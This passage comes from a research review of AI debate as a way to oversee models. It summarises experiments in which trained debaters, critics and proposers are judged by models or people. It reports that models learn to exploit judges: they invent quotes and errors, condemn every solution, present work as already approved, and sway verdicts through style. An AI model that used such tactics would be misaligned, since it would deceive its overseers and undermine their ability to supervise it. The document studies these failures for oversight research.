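The explanation that best fits the results is that debate helps when a text is hidden from the judge. In those cases, debate helped every judge except the weakest, and stronger debaters helped more. But the three hidden-text sets were also the only ones with a quote checker, and the judge's unaided accuracy was lower on them, which left more room to improve.

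Their two versions of GPQA come closest to a controlled comparison, because they use the same science questions with and without a hidden text. But the hidden text is an expert's explanation of the right answer, so the incorrect side has to find support in a document written to show that it is wrong. Any advantage for the truth may therefore come from what the document says and not from the fact that it was hidden.

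Checkable steps do not explain the pattern by themselves. A judge could check every step of a logic puzzle, yet Gemini 1.5 Pro made logical errors in nearly all the failed debates that Kenton and colleagues read. On the competition programming problems, all three pairings had the same kind of checkable evidence, but only one benefited.

The judge's ability relative to the debaters fits the results better. When no information was hidden from the judge, the weakest judges could not use the debate and the strongest did not need it, so only judges in between gained, if any did. The cleanest evidence comes from giving the same Qwen transcripts to a stronger judge, because only the judge changed. The other comparisons between judges also changed the model family and, in some cases, the task.

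A judge's accuracy without debate is still not enough to predict whether debate will help. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4 were both right about 85% of the time before they read debates on scientific and technological developments. Afterwards, GPT-5.2's accuracy rose to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell to 79.0%, though the drop was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.068).

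The incorrect side's effort also varies with the subject. *NYU Code Debates Update/Postmortem* describes a project in which people with no programming experience judged debates about what code would output. The researchers abandoned the project after two pilots, mainly because they couldn't get GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 Opus to argue competently for wrong answers to easy questions. On such questions, a large advantage for the correct side may be due more to the opponent's lack of effort than to the truth being easier to defend.

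## What happens when debaters are trained to win?

Most of the debaters described so far were not trained to debate, although Irving and colleagues designed debate as a way to train models. In a progress report on experiments in training debaters, Arnesen, Rein and Michael called such training an important next step because it would test whether debate can "withstand optimization pressure". Verdicts that are informative about an untrained model may stop being so once the model has learned how to win debates.

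### Why training is a harder test

Best-of-N sampling can only pick from what a model already writes. If one draft in 10,000 contains something that makes the judge accept almost any answer, a set of 32 drafts has about a 0.3% chance of including such a draft. A training run that produces 100,000 drafts will contain about ten. The judge rewards those ten, the model becomes more likely to write similar ones, and those earn further rewards.

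Training also lets a model apply what it learns on one question to others. Arcadia Alignment, a research group that studies debate, notes that best-of-N treats each question separately, so it cannot reveal a tactic that a model would learn because it works on every question. Results in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* suggest that such tactics generalise easily. Researchers at Google DeepMind trained a model on mathematics problems, rewarding it either for right answers or for solutions that a judge model accepted. When they repeated the training with a fifth of the problems, the model rewarded for right answers earned much less reward on new problems than on those it had practised. The gap was much smaller for the model rewarded by the judge. The researchers attribute this difference to the judge making similar mistakes on many questions, whereas mathematical skill is more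 specific to the problem.

Judge exploitation, a form of reward hacking, is winning by taking advantage of a judge's systematic errors. Debate should limit it, because the opponent has a reason to point it out. But the opponent is also trained to win, and may find other errors in the judge to exploit.

### Anthropic's 2023 experiment

Ansh Radhakrishnan ran the earliest of these experiments at Anthropic in 2023, with versions of Claude 2 as debaters and judges. The task again used hidden stories and verified quotes. Earlier attempts at Anthropic had failed because models didn't engage with their opponents over several rounds, so each side wrote a single argument without seeing the other's.

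The reward was the judge's raw score for the debater's answer minus the score for the other answer, so a decisive win earned more than a narrow one. Debaters trained this way won more often than earlier versions of themselves. Best-of-N sampling raised their ratings further.

Judge accuracy, however, was not strongly related to the debaters' ratings. Radhakrishnan thought this was probably due to the limited abilities of models at the time. When he also trained the judge, using 1,586 practice questions and their right answers, its accuracy on 500 new questions rose from 73.1% to 77.7%, averaged over debaters of different strengths. A judge that saw no arguments stayed at about 67%, even after the same training. Because the gain came from training the judge, it is not evidence that truthful positions win more often as debaters grow stronger.

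Anthropic also rated the debaters separately on right and wrong answers but published those ratings only as a chart. Differences in strength between the two sides still had a large effect on verdicts. They affected the trained judge less than the untrained one, though the trained judge could still improve.

### A calibrated judge and a small trained debater

Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) reported a clearer positive result a year later in *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*. They trained Llama 3 8B, a small open model, to hold two-round debates on the hard questions from the same reading task.

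Arnesen and colleagues began with the judge. Without further training, GPT-4-Turbo was overconfident, and it agreed with a consultant 72% of the time although the consultant was right only half the time. They fine-tuned it on the verdicts and confidence levels of human judges from the studies by Michael and colleagues and by Khan and colleagues. About one in ten of those human verdicts was wrong. The fine-tuned judge was more accurate, and its confidence matched its accuracy much more closely. Both improvements matter for training because the debaters' reward is the judge's confidence.

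The debater first learned to imitate speeches by people and by GPT-4-Turbo. It then trained by a variant of direct preference optimization, a method that shows a model two responses to the same prompt and makes the preferred one more likely, without letting the model drift too far from where it started. The steps for each practice debate were as follows:

1. The researchers pick one side as the target. In each round, it writes two versions of its speech instead of one.
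2. Each version leads to a different continuation, so two rounds produce four complete debates.
3. The judge gives its confidence in the target's answer at the end of each debate.
4. A second-round speech gets the score of the one debate that contains it. A first-round speech gets the average of its two debates.

This produces three pairs of speeches to compare. The standard method records only which speech in a pair was better. Arnesen and colleagues also used the size of the difference. If C1 and C2 are the judge's expected confidence after each speech, the target for training was

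preference for speech 1 = 1 / (1 + e^(−7(C1 − C2)))

If one speech leaves the judge 80% confident and the other 60%, the model learns to prefer the first with a strength of about 80%, while the standard method would aim for 100%. Versions that used the judge's confidence won most of their debates against the standard method. The researchers ran this training twice, without needing the correct answers to the questions. Each time they added 7,512 new pairs of speeches from 1,252 questions, so the second run learned from both sets.

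Training made the debater much more persuasive. The final version won 82.5% of its matches against the version that had only imitated speeches. The judge was also four percentage points more accurate when the final version debated a copy of itself than when the imitator did (p < 10⁻⁶). The test used 433 questions from a single dataset, so the result is well supported for this task and judge but may not hold for others.

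Consultants trained by the same method also became more convincing. The judge accepted the untrained consultant's answer 36% of the time and the fully trained consultant's about half the time, but its accuracy did not change. Khan and colleagues had found a fall in accuracy, partly because their judge accepted nearly every answer. This judge did not, so its unchanged accuracy is better evidence of what the consultants had learned.

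### What an opponent changes during training

Arnesen and colleagues found that debaters nearly doubled the number of words they quoted from the story over training. Consultants quoted 70% less, although that trend was barely significant. By the end, 98% of what consultants quoted in their second speech had already appeared in their first.

They also gave the transcripts to GPT-4o, which had not been used in training. The win rates of successive debater versions under GPT-4o and the original judge had a correlation of 0.98, compared with 0.51 for consultants. Consultants had apparently learned to persuade the original judge in particular, while debaters had learned to persuade other judges too.

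Rebuttals seem to have contributed little. The judge was as accurate after one round as after two. Accuracy averaged 77% in debates and 75% when the judge read arguments for opposite answers from two consultants who hadn't seen each other's speeches.

Having an opponent may matter more during training than during the debate that the judge reads. Arnesen and colleagues tested this with models that gave only one speech each, so the judge saw the same kind of transcript whether the speeches came from debaters or from two consultants, and only the models' training differed. In the second half of training, the judge was more accurate with every version of the debaters than with any version of the consultants, though the difference from the final consultants was not significant. An unsupported claim may win over a judge that hears only one side, but it is less likely to succeed next to a well-supported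 speech for the other answer.

### Did training help the right side more?

The published results don't include separate win rates for right and wrong answers, so they don't show how much the debater improved at arguing for each. But in self-play, a four-point gain in judge accuracy means it improved more at arguing for right answers. If accuracy rose from 75% to 79%, for example, which fits the average of 77%, the right side's advantage grew from about 190 to 230 Elo points.

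That is a small change next to the jump in persuasiveness, though the two figures are hard to compare. A debater won a question if the judge's average confidence in that debater over both assignments was above 50%, so a small but consistent edge could produce a lopsided win rate.

The advantage also grew on questions where the debater was likely to be wrong. Arnesen and colleagues let the imitating model choose which answer to defend, and it chose correctly 66% of the time. The judge was right in 65.7% of debates on the questions the model got wrong and 82.5% on the others. Judge accuracy rose with debater skill in both groups (p < 10⁻⁴ in each). This matters because a gain limited to easy questions would be of little use for supervising a model on questions it gets wrong.

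This training pressure is weak compared with what a developer could apply. The debater had 8 billion parameters and the judge was a much larger model, so the judge's only disadvantage was that it could not see the story. Arnesen and colleagues acknowledge that stronger debaters might find ways to confuse the judge that theirs did not.

### From better verdicts to better answers

In *Empirical Progress on Debate*, a 2024 talk on this line of research, one of the researchers said that debate had so far improved the judge's accuracy, while the real goal was to make the trained models more accurate. A model that always has to argue for an assigned answer doesn't learn which answer to give.

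Several experiments in 2026 therefore used proposer-critic debate. They can't measure the correct-side advantage directly, but they depend on the same assumption, that true answers are easier to defend. If so, a proposer trained to win should give more true answers, but not if skilled critics can defeat them as easily as false ones.

The most thorough of these experiments is in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*. The Google DeepMind team trained a model in the class of Gemini 2.5 Flash, a mid-sized Google model, to play both proposer and critic on competition mathematics. The judge was Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a smaller model that stayed fixed throughout training and could solve 66.7% of the test problems itself. The trained model's accuracy started slightly below the judge's and soon passed it.

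For each problem, the proposer wrote a solution and the critic replied to it. The judge then voted eight times on whether the final answer was right. If six votes favoured the proposer, it earned 0.75 and the critic 0.25. The researchers compared this with training a proposer on the judge's votes alone, with no critic, and with training it on the correct answers. These are the best accuracies the models reached on new problems:

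| Source of the reward | Peak accuracy of the proposer |
|---|---|
| Judge alone | 72.6% |
| Judge after hearing a critic | 74.7% |
| Correct answers | 77.3% |

Debate recovered about 45% of the gap between training on a judge and training on the truth. That is a gain of two percentage points, and the 45% figure depends on a single run trained on correct answers. The researchers calculated a 99.9% probability that debate had the higher peak, but they note that this is overconfident because the calculation treats several attempts at one problem as independent.

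Without a critic, the proposer's accuracy fell after its peak even as its reward kept rising, whereas training with a critic kept accuracy close to its peak. A developer who lacks the right answers can't tell when accuracy has peaked, so a method that keeps accuracy high is more useful than one that reaches high accuracy only briefly.

### Why the judge's reliability matters

The team measured the judge's reliability with the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC). A value of 1 means perfect verdicts and 0 means that they are unrelated to the truth. If TP and TN are the right solutions accepted and the wrong ones rejected, and FP and FN are the wrong ones accepted and the right ones rejected, then

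MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN))

An invented example shows why accuracy is not enough. Of 100 solutions, 75 are right and 25 are wrong. At first the judge accepts 70 of the right ones and 15 of the wrong ones, for an accuracy of 80% and an MCC of 0.40. After the proposer learns to be more convincing, the judge accepts 74 right solutions and 23 wrong ones. Accuracy falls only to 76%, but the MCC falls to 0.17, and the proposer is now rewarded almost as often for a wrong solution as for a right one.

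Without a critic, the judge's MCC fell steadily. The proposer learned to present solutions as though someone had already approved them, and the judge's written assessments shrank from about 3,000 words to 500. With a critic, the MCC held up for much longer, and the judge kept working through the solutions step by step.

An extra turn, in which the proposer answered the critic, helped when the judge was weaker. To weaken the judge, the researchers stopped it from reasoning privately and limited its reply to fewer than 50 words. Its MCC then held up best with the rebuttal, less well with a critic alone, and worst with no critic. With the rebuttal, the proposer became nearly as accurate as it had with the normal judge and no rebuttal. But the critic mostly bluffed, inventing quotes and errors, and the proposer turned to emphasis and accusation in its rebuttals.

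### What critics learned

Critics were also the main threat to the experiment, because the judge favoured long replies. In early runs without a length limit, critiques kept getting longer until the critic won on almost every problem. The researchers then penalised critiques above a limit of 50, 100 or 150 words, and all three limits kept the game balanced. They think training with debate will probably lead players to exploit the judge unless something restrains them. However, the limits also prevent a critic from explaining a subtle error at length, even when the judge would benefit.

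Rewards affected the critic's behavior more than instructions did. One version of its prompt told it to confirm correct solutions and treated misleading the judge as a failure, while another told it to make the strongest case against every solution. After training, critics behaved the same way under both. They had often conceded early on that a solution was right, but by the end they rarely did. Instead, they pointed to steps that the proposer really had skipped or quibbled over the wording of the problem.

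The same incentive to win also favoured the truth when the researchers told the proposer to give wrong answers. At first it did, sometimes so clumsily that it revealed its instructions, but during training it learned to ignore them and solve the problems because that was an easier way to win. Its peak accuracy was similar to that of a proposer with normal instructions. However, a prompt to give wrong answers is a mild form of misalignment, and a model that had learned to deceive might not stop so readily.

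Another experiment bears directly on whether the truth is easier to defend. The researchers froze the proposer and trained the critic on problems with known answers. In one version, the critic had to say whether a solution was right, and it learned to do this reasonably well. In the other, it was rewarded for leading the judge to the right verdict, and it improved slowly. The researchers suspect that the judge's votes were too noisy to learn from, or that the judge too rarely changed its initial assessment.

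A critic that can recognise the truth may therefore still struggle to communicate it. The problem is worse in ordinary debate training, where the critic earns its reward by arguing against every solution, so it can learn to attack correct solutions as well as expose wrong ones.

### Better answers from a misled judge

In a concurrent experiment, critics did take over. The debaters were copies of Qwen3-30B-A3B, an open model from Alibaba. The judge was Llama 3.1 8B, a much weaker model, in some runs and the same Qwen model in others. The problems again came from competition mathematics, but from an older and easier set. The proposer's accuracy rose throughout training. With the weak judge, it ended higher than in training without a critic but lower than in training that rewarded correct answers directly.

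In four-turn debates, where the critic had the last word, the weak judge's reliability dropped sharply after the first 50 training steps because it rejected more and more correct solutions. The critic had learned to condemn every solution in harsh language, and sometimes to withhold its criticism until the proposer could no longer respond. The stronger judge's reliability declined more slowly and by less.

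It may seem odd that answers improved while verdicts deteriorated, but a proposer needs only a reward that is higher on average for right answers than for wrong ones. Two invented judges illustrate this, each looking at solutions of which three quarters are right:

| | Accepts right solutions | Accepts wrong solutions | Judge accuracy | Benefit to the proposer of being right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
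| Misled by the critic | 30% | 5% | 46% | 25 points |
| Misled by the proposer | 98% | 90% | 76% | 8 points |

The first judge is wrong more than half the time, but it still gives the proposer a good incentive to be right. The second seems fairly accurate but has almost stopped distinguishing truth from falsehood. So a critic that exploits the judge harms the proposer's training less than a proposer that exploits the judge, as long as the critic's attacks succeed more often on wrong solutions than on correct ones.

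The experiment is preliminary. The charts come from a single random seed, and the researchers spent more effort on the debate prompts than on the prompts for the comparison without a critic. They describe the results as signs of life rather than evidence that one method is better.

### How much does training the critic add?

In 2026, Arcadia Alignment replaced training with a form of best-of-N, which takes less compute. For each question, a model wrote 50 solutions and 50 critiques of each one. In some tests, it also wrote 20 rebuttals to each critique. A weaker judge scored every combination. The researchers could then calculate which solution a more heavily optimised proposer would choose, and how a more heavily optimised critic would change that choice.

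In principle, a stronger critic should help correct solutions win. Suppose a wrong solution scores 0.9 after an ordinary critique but 0.1 after the best critique, which finds the bug. A correct solution scores 0.7 after an ordinary critique and 0.6 after the best one. A proposer will then submit the wrong solution if it faces ordinary critiques and the correct one if it faces the best critiques.

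Arcadia Alignment tested this with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the debater and an open Qwen model as the main judge. The 28 questions covered programming, visual puzzles and formal proofs. With no critic, stronger selection made the proposer win more often on the programming questions but be right less often. Adding a critic reversed this. A rebuttal helped further on programming and puzzles but reduced accuracy on proofs. Giving the proposer more room to think instead, so that it used as many words as a whole debate, matched these gains on proofs but not on programming and puzzles.

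Optimising the critic by choosing the best of ten critiques gave about the same accuracy as using an ordinary critique. But on five of the ten programming questions, the stronger critic helped because it found an input on which the program failed. On one question where even the best critique could not identify such an input, optimising the critic lowered accuracy.

A later analysis of the same data found that extra critiques helped mainly when the judge's scores were averaged over all of them. Selecting the most damaging critique added little further benefit, except on programming questions with rebuttals. This suggests that the critics help more by providing several opinions than by acting as opponents.

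The result doesn't rule out a benefit from training critics. The estimates became noisier as selection grew stronger, so the experiment could have missed a small gain, and the proposer may have been too weak to get past an ordinary critic. To save money, Claude also wrote its critiques without private reasoning, so they often raised several false objections before a real one, which could make the judge distrust them.

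### Why the 2026 results differ

The three experiments seem to disagree about whether debate protects the judge and whether critics need training, but they differed in ways that could account for much of this:

| | Gemini experiment | Qwen experiment | Arcadia Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| How debaters improved | Reinforcement learning | Reinforcement learning | Selection among samples |
| Room to improve at the start | Considerable | Little, until the researchers shortened the model's reasoning | Considerable, on questions chosen for it |
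| Limit on each critique | 50 to 150 words | 768 tokens | One to three paragraphs |
| Judge's reliability | Held up for much longer with a critic | Fell as critics improved | Better with a critic on programming and proofs |
| Effect on the proposer | Slightly higher peak, and no decline afterwards | Higher accuracy with a weak judge | Higher accuracy with a critic, trained or not |

The proposer's initial accuracy matters because it determines how a critic can win. The Qwen model had nearly mastered its problems, and *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* suggests that this is why the researchers limited its reasoning to 768 tokens. When a proposer is right nine times out of ten, an honest critic wins at most one debate in ten, and the critic can exceed that rate only by defeating correct solutions. The problems in the Gemini experiment were harder, so the critic had more real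 mistakes to find.

The length limits probably mattered as well. A critique of 768 tokens can run to several hundred words, far more than the Google DeepMind team allowed. When that team removed its limit, the critic dominated there too. The judges also differed in ability, and the Gemini experiment averaged eight votes, which are harder to sway than one. Because these differences occurred together, we can't tell how much each contributed.

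The disagreement over training the critic is harder to explain. The Google DeepMind team found that critics that did not learn were no better than no critic, so it concluded that proposer and critic must learn together. Arcadia Alignment found the ordinary critic sufficient. Perhaps a proposer needs long training to find a fixed critic's weaknesses, and choosing among 20 solutions isn't enough to find them. Both findings are tentative, because the Google DeepMind tests were preliminary and Arcadia Alignment's question set was small.

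The two kinds of exploitation also differ in how easily a developer without an answer key can notice them. A critic that has taken over wins nearly every debate, which shows up in the rewards. A proposer's rewards rise both when it learns to fool the judge and when it gets better at mathematics, so the developer can't tell from the rewards alone which has happened.

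## How much depends on who judges?

Most of the experiments so far varied the debaters and kept the judge fixed. When researchers did change the judge, stronger model judges were more accurate on the reading task, and trained critics misled a weak judge more easily than a strong one. Debate is meant for supervising systems far more capable than the people checking them, so it matters how often the correct side wins as the gap in ability between debaters and judge grows.

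### Rating the judge against the debaters

Engels and colleagues studied this distance with 13 models, ranging from a small Llama model to a version of GPT-4o from early 2025. They gave each model two ratings, one for its results as a judge and one for its results as a debater. One model wrote both sides of a three-round debate and another judged it. The judge won if it picked the right answer, and the two debaters won together if it picked the wrong one. If J is the judge's rating and D is the debaters' rating, then

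judge accuracy = 1 / (1 + 10^((D − J)/400))

In Khan and colleagues' tournament, a debater's rating measured how often it beat other debaters before the same judge. Here the two debaters count as one team, although one argues for the truth. Both are copies of the same model, so persuasiveness helps them equally and cancels out, and D measures only how often their debates lead judges to the wrong answer.

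This formula has the same form as the one for self-play, with J − D in place of the correct-side advantage, so the gap between the two ratings is the correct-side advantage for that pair of debater and judge. As debaters became more capable, D would fall if their added strength helped the truth, as Khan and colleagues found, and rise if it helped falsehood.

On TruthfulQA, a more capable judge widened the correct side's advantage, but more capable debaters left it about the same. The pattern was similar on the QuALITY stories and on logic puzzles. On BoolQ, the advantage stayed mostly flat in both cases.

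In an invented example, a judge rated 200 is right 76% of the time when watching debaters rated 0. If a much more capable model with the same debater rating replaces the debaters, accuracy stays at 76%. If a weaker judge rated 50 replaces the original judge, accuracy falls to 57%. When the debater rating D doesn't change with capability, a wider capability gap between debaters and judge lowers accuracy only if the judge is weaker.

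The stronger debaters were no better at misleading a given judge, which is reassuring. But this result doesn't support a growing advantage for truthful positions, even on the stories where Khan and colleagues had found one. Engels and colleagues used only 20 questions from each dataset, too few to rule out a modest trend in either direction.

They also estimated how well debate would work across a large gap in ability. A trusted judge would first supervise a slightly stronger model, which would then judge a stronger one, and so on up to the target. Every step has to succeed, so two steps that each work 80% of the time both work only 64% of the time. With the best number of steps, they calculated a success rate of 51.7% for a gap of 400 points in general ability, and the rate approached 50% as the gap widened. A judge who guesses is also right 50% of the time, so debate would be almost useless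 across a gap that large.

That figure is a projection from fitted lines. The strongest and weakest models in the debate experiment were only 274 points apart on Chatbot Arena, the source of the general ability scores, so nobody observed a 400-point gap. The projection also assumes that the lines stay straight beyond the models tested.

### The same debaters before people and models

The experiments in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* kept the debaters fixed and changed the judge. The researchers wrote 100 pairs of claims about ten scientific and technological developments that most people know little about. In one pair, the true claim is that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s, which held back an existing market. The false claim is that the government funded exploratory research and then concluded such flights were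 not viable.

Claude Opus 4.5 argued both sides for three rounds, with at most 100 words per turn. The debates had no hidden text or quote checker, and the researchers told the human judges not to look anything up, so the side with the false claim could deny plain facts. In the debate about supersonic flight, for example, one side described the Concorde's commercial service, and the other replied that a government can't ban something that doesn't exist.

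Among the 92 people who each judged one debate, accuracy rose from 41.3% beforehand to 57.6% afterwards, a significant change (p = 0.028). Among the 80 judges in the consultancy condition, it went from 51.3% to 48.8% (p = 1.0).

Debate and consultancy differed more clearly in how judges changed their minds. After a debate, 35% of the judges who had been wrong switched to the right answer, and 11% of those who had been right switched to the wrong one. After a consultancy, with a lone consultant, the figures were 41% and 44%. Consultancy also raised judges' average confidence by 16 points on a 100-point scale, compared with 10 points for debate.

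The gain for human judges is still easy to overstate. With 92 people, 57.6% has a margin of error of about ten points, so it isn't clearly better than a coin flip. The debate group also happened to start ten points below the consultancy group. The groups' final scores differ by nine points, which could be chance in samples of this size.

The researchers also tested whether judges learned something about the topic beyond the claim being debated. Another 89 people read a debate and then answered a related question. They were right 58.4% of the time, which was not significantly better than guessing.

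Each of the five commercial models that judged the debates made between 190 and 198 judgements, and the researchers also tested three small open models. The p-values allow for multiple comparisons:

| Judge | Accuracy before the debate | Accuracy after the debate | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% | 0.16 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% | 1.0 |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.8% | 1.0 |
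| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 78.9% | 0.068 |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.8% | 90.4% | 0.044 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 74.4% | 62.8% | 0.17 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 72.3% | 47.5% | below 0.01 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 68.2% | 58.6% | 0.48 |

Only GPT-5.2 improved significantly, and only Gemma got significantly worse. Claude Sonnet 4 also lost accuracy after consultancies, from 84.4% to 76.6% (p = 0.041), so its results give no reason to prefer debate.

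Because both debaters were copies of one model, the judge's accuracy after a debate can be converted into an Elo advantage for the correct side. With Claude Opus 4.5 debating, this advantage ranges from about −17 points with Gemma as judge to about 550 with Gemini 3 Flash, and is about 50 with human judges. It therefore depends on the judge as well as the debater. Much of the range comes from what the judges already knew, since the commercial models were right at least 84% of the time before reading anything.

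The small open models seem to have judged more by the order of the arguments than by their content. Llama was right 83% of the time when the argument for the true claim came first and 42% when it came second. For Gemma, the figures were 68% and 27%. The researchers presented every debate in both orders, so these effects show up as low accuracy instead of a false gain.

The researchers suggest that debate helps most when it gives judges information they lack and when the gap between debater and judge is moderate. The human results fit the first idea, since people had the most to learn. They fit the second less well, because people improved even though the gap between them and Claude Opus 4.5 is presumably the largest in the study. A four-billion-parameter model started with far more correct answers than the human judges but ended with fewer. How well a judge can follow an argument seems to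 matter separately from how much it knows.

### What judges believe beforehand

Before the debate, the researchers asked each person about the general topic, for instance whether anyone has ever developed reliable supersonic aircraft. The 45 people who answered incorrectly were right about the specific claim 20% of the time before the debate and 44.4% afterwards. The 47 who answered correctly went from 61.7% to 70.2%. Neither change is statistically significant on its own, and the people who answered incorrectly had more room to improve.

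In Rahman and colleagues' study, GPT-4o argued about COVID-19 claims with cited sources, and the opposite group of judges benefited more. Debate's lead over consultancy was about three times as large among judges with mainstream views as among sceptics. The comparison isn't exact, since the earlier result is a gain over the judges' previous answers, not a lead over consultancy.

The type of belief may explain part of the disagreement. Someone who guesses that nobody has made mirror-image molecules has little invested in the guess, while someone sceptical of mainstream views on COVID-19 has probably heard the opposing arguments and has replies ready. The overall gain was also smaller on COVID-19 (6.9 points) than on the science claims (16.3 points), but the COVID-19 judges started from a much higher accuracy.

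Models already answered too many questions correctly for a similar test, so the researchers used instructions to give some judges the true general belief and others the false one. Debates reinforced whichever belief a judge had been given. They raised Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy from 91.4% to 93.4% when it had the true belief and lowered it from 13.1% to 8.1% when it had the false one. Neither change was significant, but GPT-5.2's accuracy moved in the same directions by more than 11 points each time.

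Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy, by contrast, rose from 3.5% to 20.2% with the false belief and from 50.3% to 60.1% overall (p < 0.001). GPT-4o also improved overall, from 53.8% to 60.9% (p = 0.022).

A belief assigned by instruction may not work like one the model already holds. The researchers had told the judges to answer from the assigned perspective but to revise it if the debate gave strong enough reasons, and a model could do the first and neglect the second. But in Rahman and colleagues' study, model judges with assigned personas were more accurate than models without personas and than people, so assigning a model a viewpoint doesn't always make it a worse judge.

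### Panels of judges

If one judge is unreliable, several might do better. To test this with people, the researchers sorted 216 participants from their experiments into 72 groups of three who had read the same debate. The accuracy of the groups' majority answers rose from 43.1% before the debate to 62.5% after it, and from 45.8% to 65.3% with votes weighted by confidence (p = 0.028 for both).

Human judges scored highest in the study with the weighted vote, but most of the gain came from the debate, and the vote magnified it. If three people judge independently and each is right 45% of the time, their majority is right about 43% of the time. If a debate raises each of them to 60%, the majority reaches about 65%. The individuals gain 15 points and the panel gains 22, because majority voting lowers accuracy that is below 50% and raises accuracy that is above it. Real groups gain less when their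 members make the same mistakes, which is likely if they have read the same transcript.

Discussing the debate did not clearly improve judges' accuracy. Groups of two to four people talked for three to ten minutes with a neutral coordinator. Their accuracy was 63.0% before the discussion and 62.2% after it, while their average confidence rose from 65.8 to 71.1. When one person discussed the debate with two models instead, accuracy rose from 54.3% to 57.1%, which was not a significant change.

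Panels of models did worse when they had to agree. Three copies of Claude Sonnet 4, some with the true belief and some with the false one, were right 49.0% of the time after the debate and 44.0% after reaching consensus (p = 0.022). Most of the loss came from panels in which the majority had the true belief. When the copies did not have to agree, a copy in the minority changed its answer 25% of the time and a copy in the majority 8%. Copies with the right answer switched somewhat more often than copies with the wrong one, but that difference was not significant.

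Panels of seven copies of one model were not significantly more accurate than panels of three. Copies share the same weaknesses, so an argument that misleads one will probably mislead most of them. Mixed panels did better. When seven judges drawn from five models discussed the debate, their accuracy rose from 58.3% to 64.3% (p = 0.006). Those judges also had different demographic personas, so either the mix of models or the personas could explain the improvement.

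### When style moves the verdict

All of these experiments test whether judges recognise the better case. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, examined whether a debater's writing style can change the verdict when the evidence stays the same. They used four detective stories, including one about a stolen diamond necklace. One side accused the culprit and the other accused an innocent suspect. Judges had not read the story, and each debater could interpret the facts but not invent any.

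They then rewrote one side's speeches in one of four styles:

- anchoring, which keeps returning to facts from that side's opening;
- logical fallacies;
- professional jargon;
- extra length.

The researchers applied each style to the true accusation in some debates and to the false one in others. With two versions of each combination and one plain debate per story, this made 68 debates. Each of 369 people read one debate and named the suspect they thought was guilty, earning a small bonus if they were right.

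Across all four styles, the verdict shifted 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used the style (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2, p = 0.002). The estimates for single styles ranged from 7.1 points for fallacies to 11.1 for length, but none was significant, so the evidence supports only an effect of the styles taken together. The data gave no sign that one style worked better than another.

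How far the 8.6 points generalise depends partly on how the debates were selected. Before showing the debates to people, Liu and colleagues tested each one on six model judges. They kept a rewritten debate only if it moved at least one model towards the styled side and moved none away, and otherwise wrote a new version. Without this screening, the average effect would probably be smaller. But training a debater on a judge's verdicts also selects for whatever moves the judge, and far more thoroughly, so the screened debates resemble what a trained debater would learn to produce.

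The researchers also left the opponent's speeches unchanged when they rewrote the other side's, so the opponent could not point out a fallacy or object to the jargon. The effect might be smaller in a live debate, where the opponent could respond.

The plain debates also complicate the 8.6-point estimate. The first speaker won 66.9% of debates when it used one of the styles and 49.7% when its opponent did, and the estimate is half that difference. But the first speaker won 70.8% of the plain debates, so using a style did not raise its win rate, and the whole shift came from styling the second speaker's case. Only 72 people judged plain debates, so this pattern may be chance.

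### What style does to the correct side

A style effect that ignores truth helps whoever uses it. In Liu and colleagues' statistical model, it is worth about 64 Elo points. The table applies that figure, and a much stronger invented style worth 400 points, to debaters whose correct-side advantage is 200 points without any style:

| Who uses the style | Right answer wins, 64-point style | Right answer wins, 400-point style |
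|---|---|---|
| Neither side, or both sides | 76% | 76% |
| Only the correct side | 82% | 97% |
| Only the incorrect side | 69% | 24% |
| One side, chosen at random | 75% | 60% |

If a style sways the judge, its effects cancel out when both sides use it equally well. If only one side, chosen at random, uses it, a weak effect barely lowers the correct side's average win rate, while a strong one moves that rate towards 50%. The correct side is hurt most if its opponent relies on style more, which is plausible because a debater with less evidence has more reason to.

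Style can also make debaters more skilful without making the truth more likely to win. If a debater improves only by learning to write in a way judges like, its ratings on right and wrong answers rise by the same amount, so its correct-side advantage stays the same however many debates it wins against weaker opponents. The flat debater ratings that Engels and colleagues found are consistent with this, although their experiment can't show that style was the cause.

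In the detective debates, the truthful side had hardly any advantage to begin with. Across all 369 people, the right suspect won about 52% of the time, and about as often in the plain debates. Accuracy depended heavily on the story. Among the 242 people whose written explanations the researchers analysed, it ranged from 29% for a story about a missing briefcase to 72% for one about a missing quarterback.

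Liu and colleagues also report that judges were right 63% of the time when the true accusation came first and 41% when it came second, a bigger difference than any of the styles made. But the speaking order was fixed within each story, and the true accusation always came first in the same two stories, so those stories may have been easier.

Only 88 of the 297 judges who read a styled debate correctly named the side that used the style. Those 88 chose that side 48% of the time, compared with 63% for everyone else. They were no better at finding the culprit, though, since the styled side was right half the time.

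Judges' confidence was not a good sign of accuracy either. Fewer than half of the most confident judges were right. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, by contrast, judges who were at least 75% confident after a debate were right 74% of the time, compared with 61% overall. Weighting votes by confidence worked for the panels in that study, but it would not have worked here.

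The kind of evidence judges relied on mattered more. People who explained their choice by physical evidence were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% for the others. In the necklace story, the culprit's pointed heels had left marks in a thick carpet, while the innocent colonel had pockets large enough to hide a necklace. There, judges who relied on physical evidence were right in 29 of 34 cases, and the rest in 4 of 16. Physical evidence didn't help in the quarterback story, and few people cited it in the two hardest stories. The overall difference therefore partly reflects which stories had a decisive clue.

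## Why would the truthful side have an edge, and what could remove it?

The experiments so far measure how often the correct side wins but provide little evidence about why. The cause matters because only some of the possible causes would persist as models improve. Four explanations each fit part of the evidence, and several may be true at once.

### Four explanations

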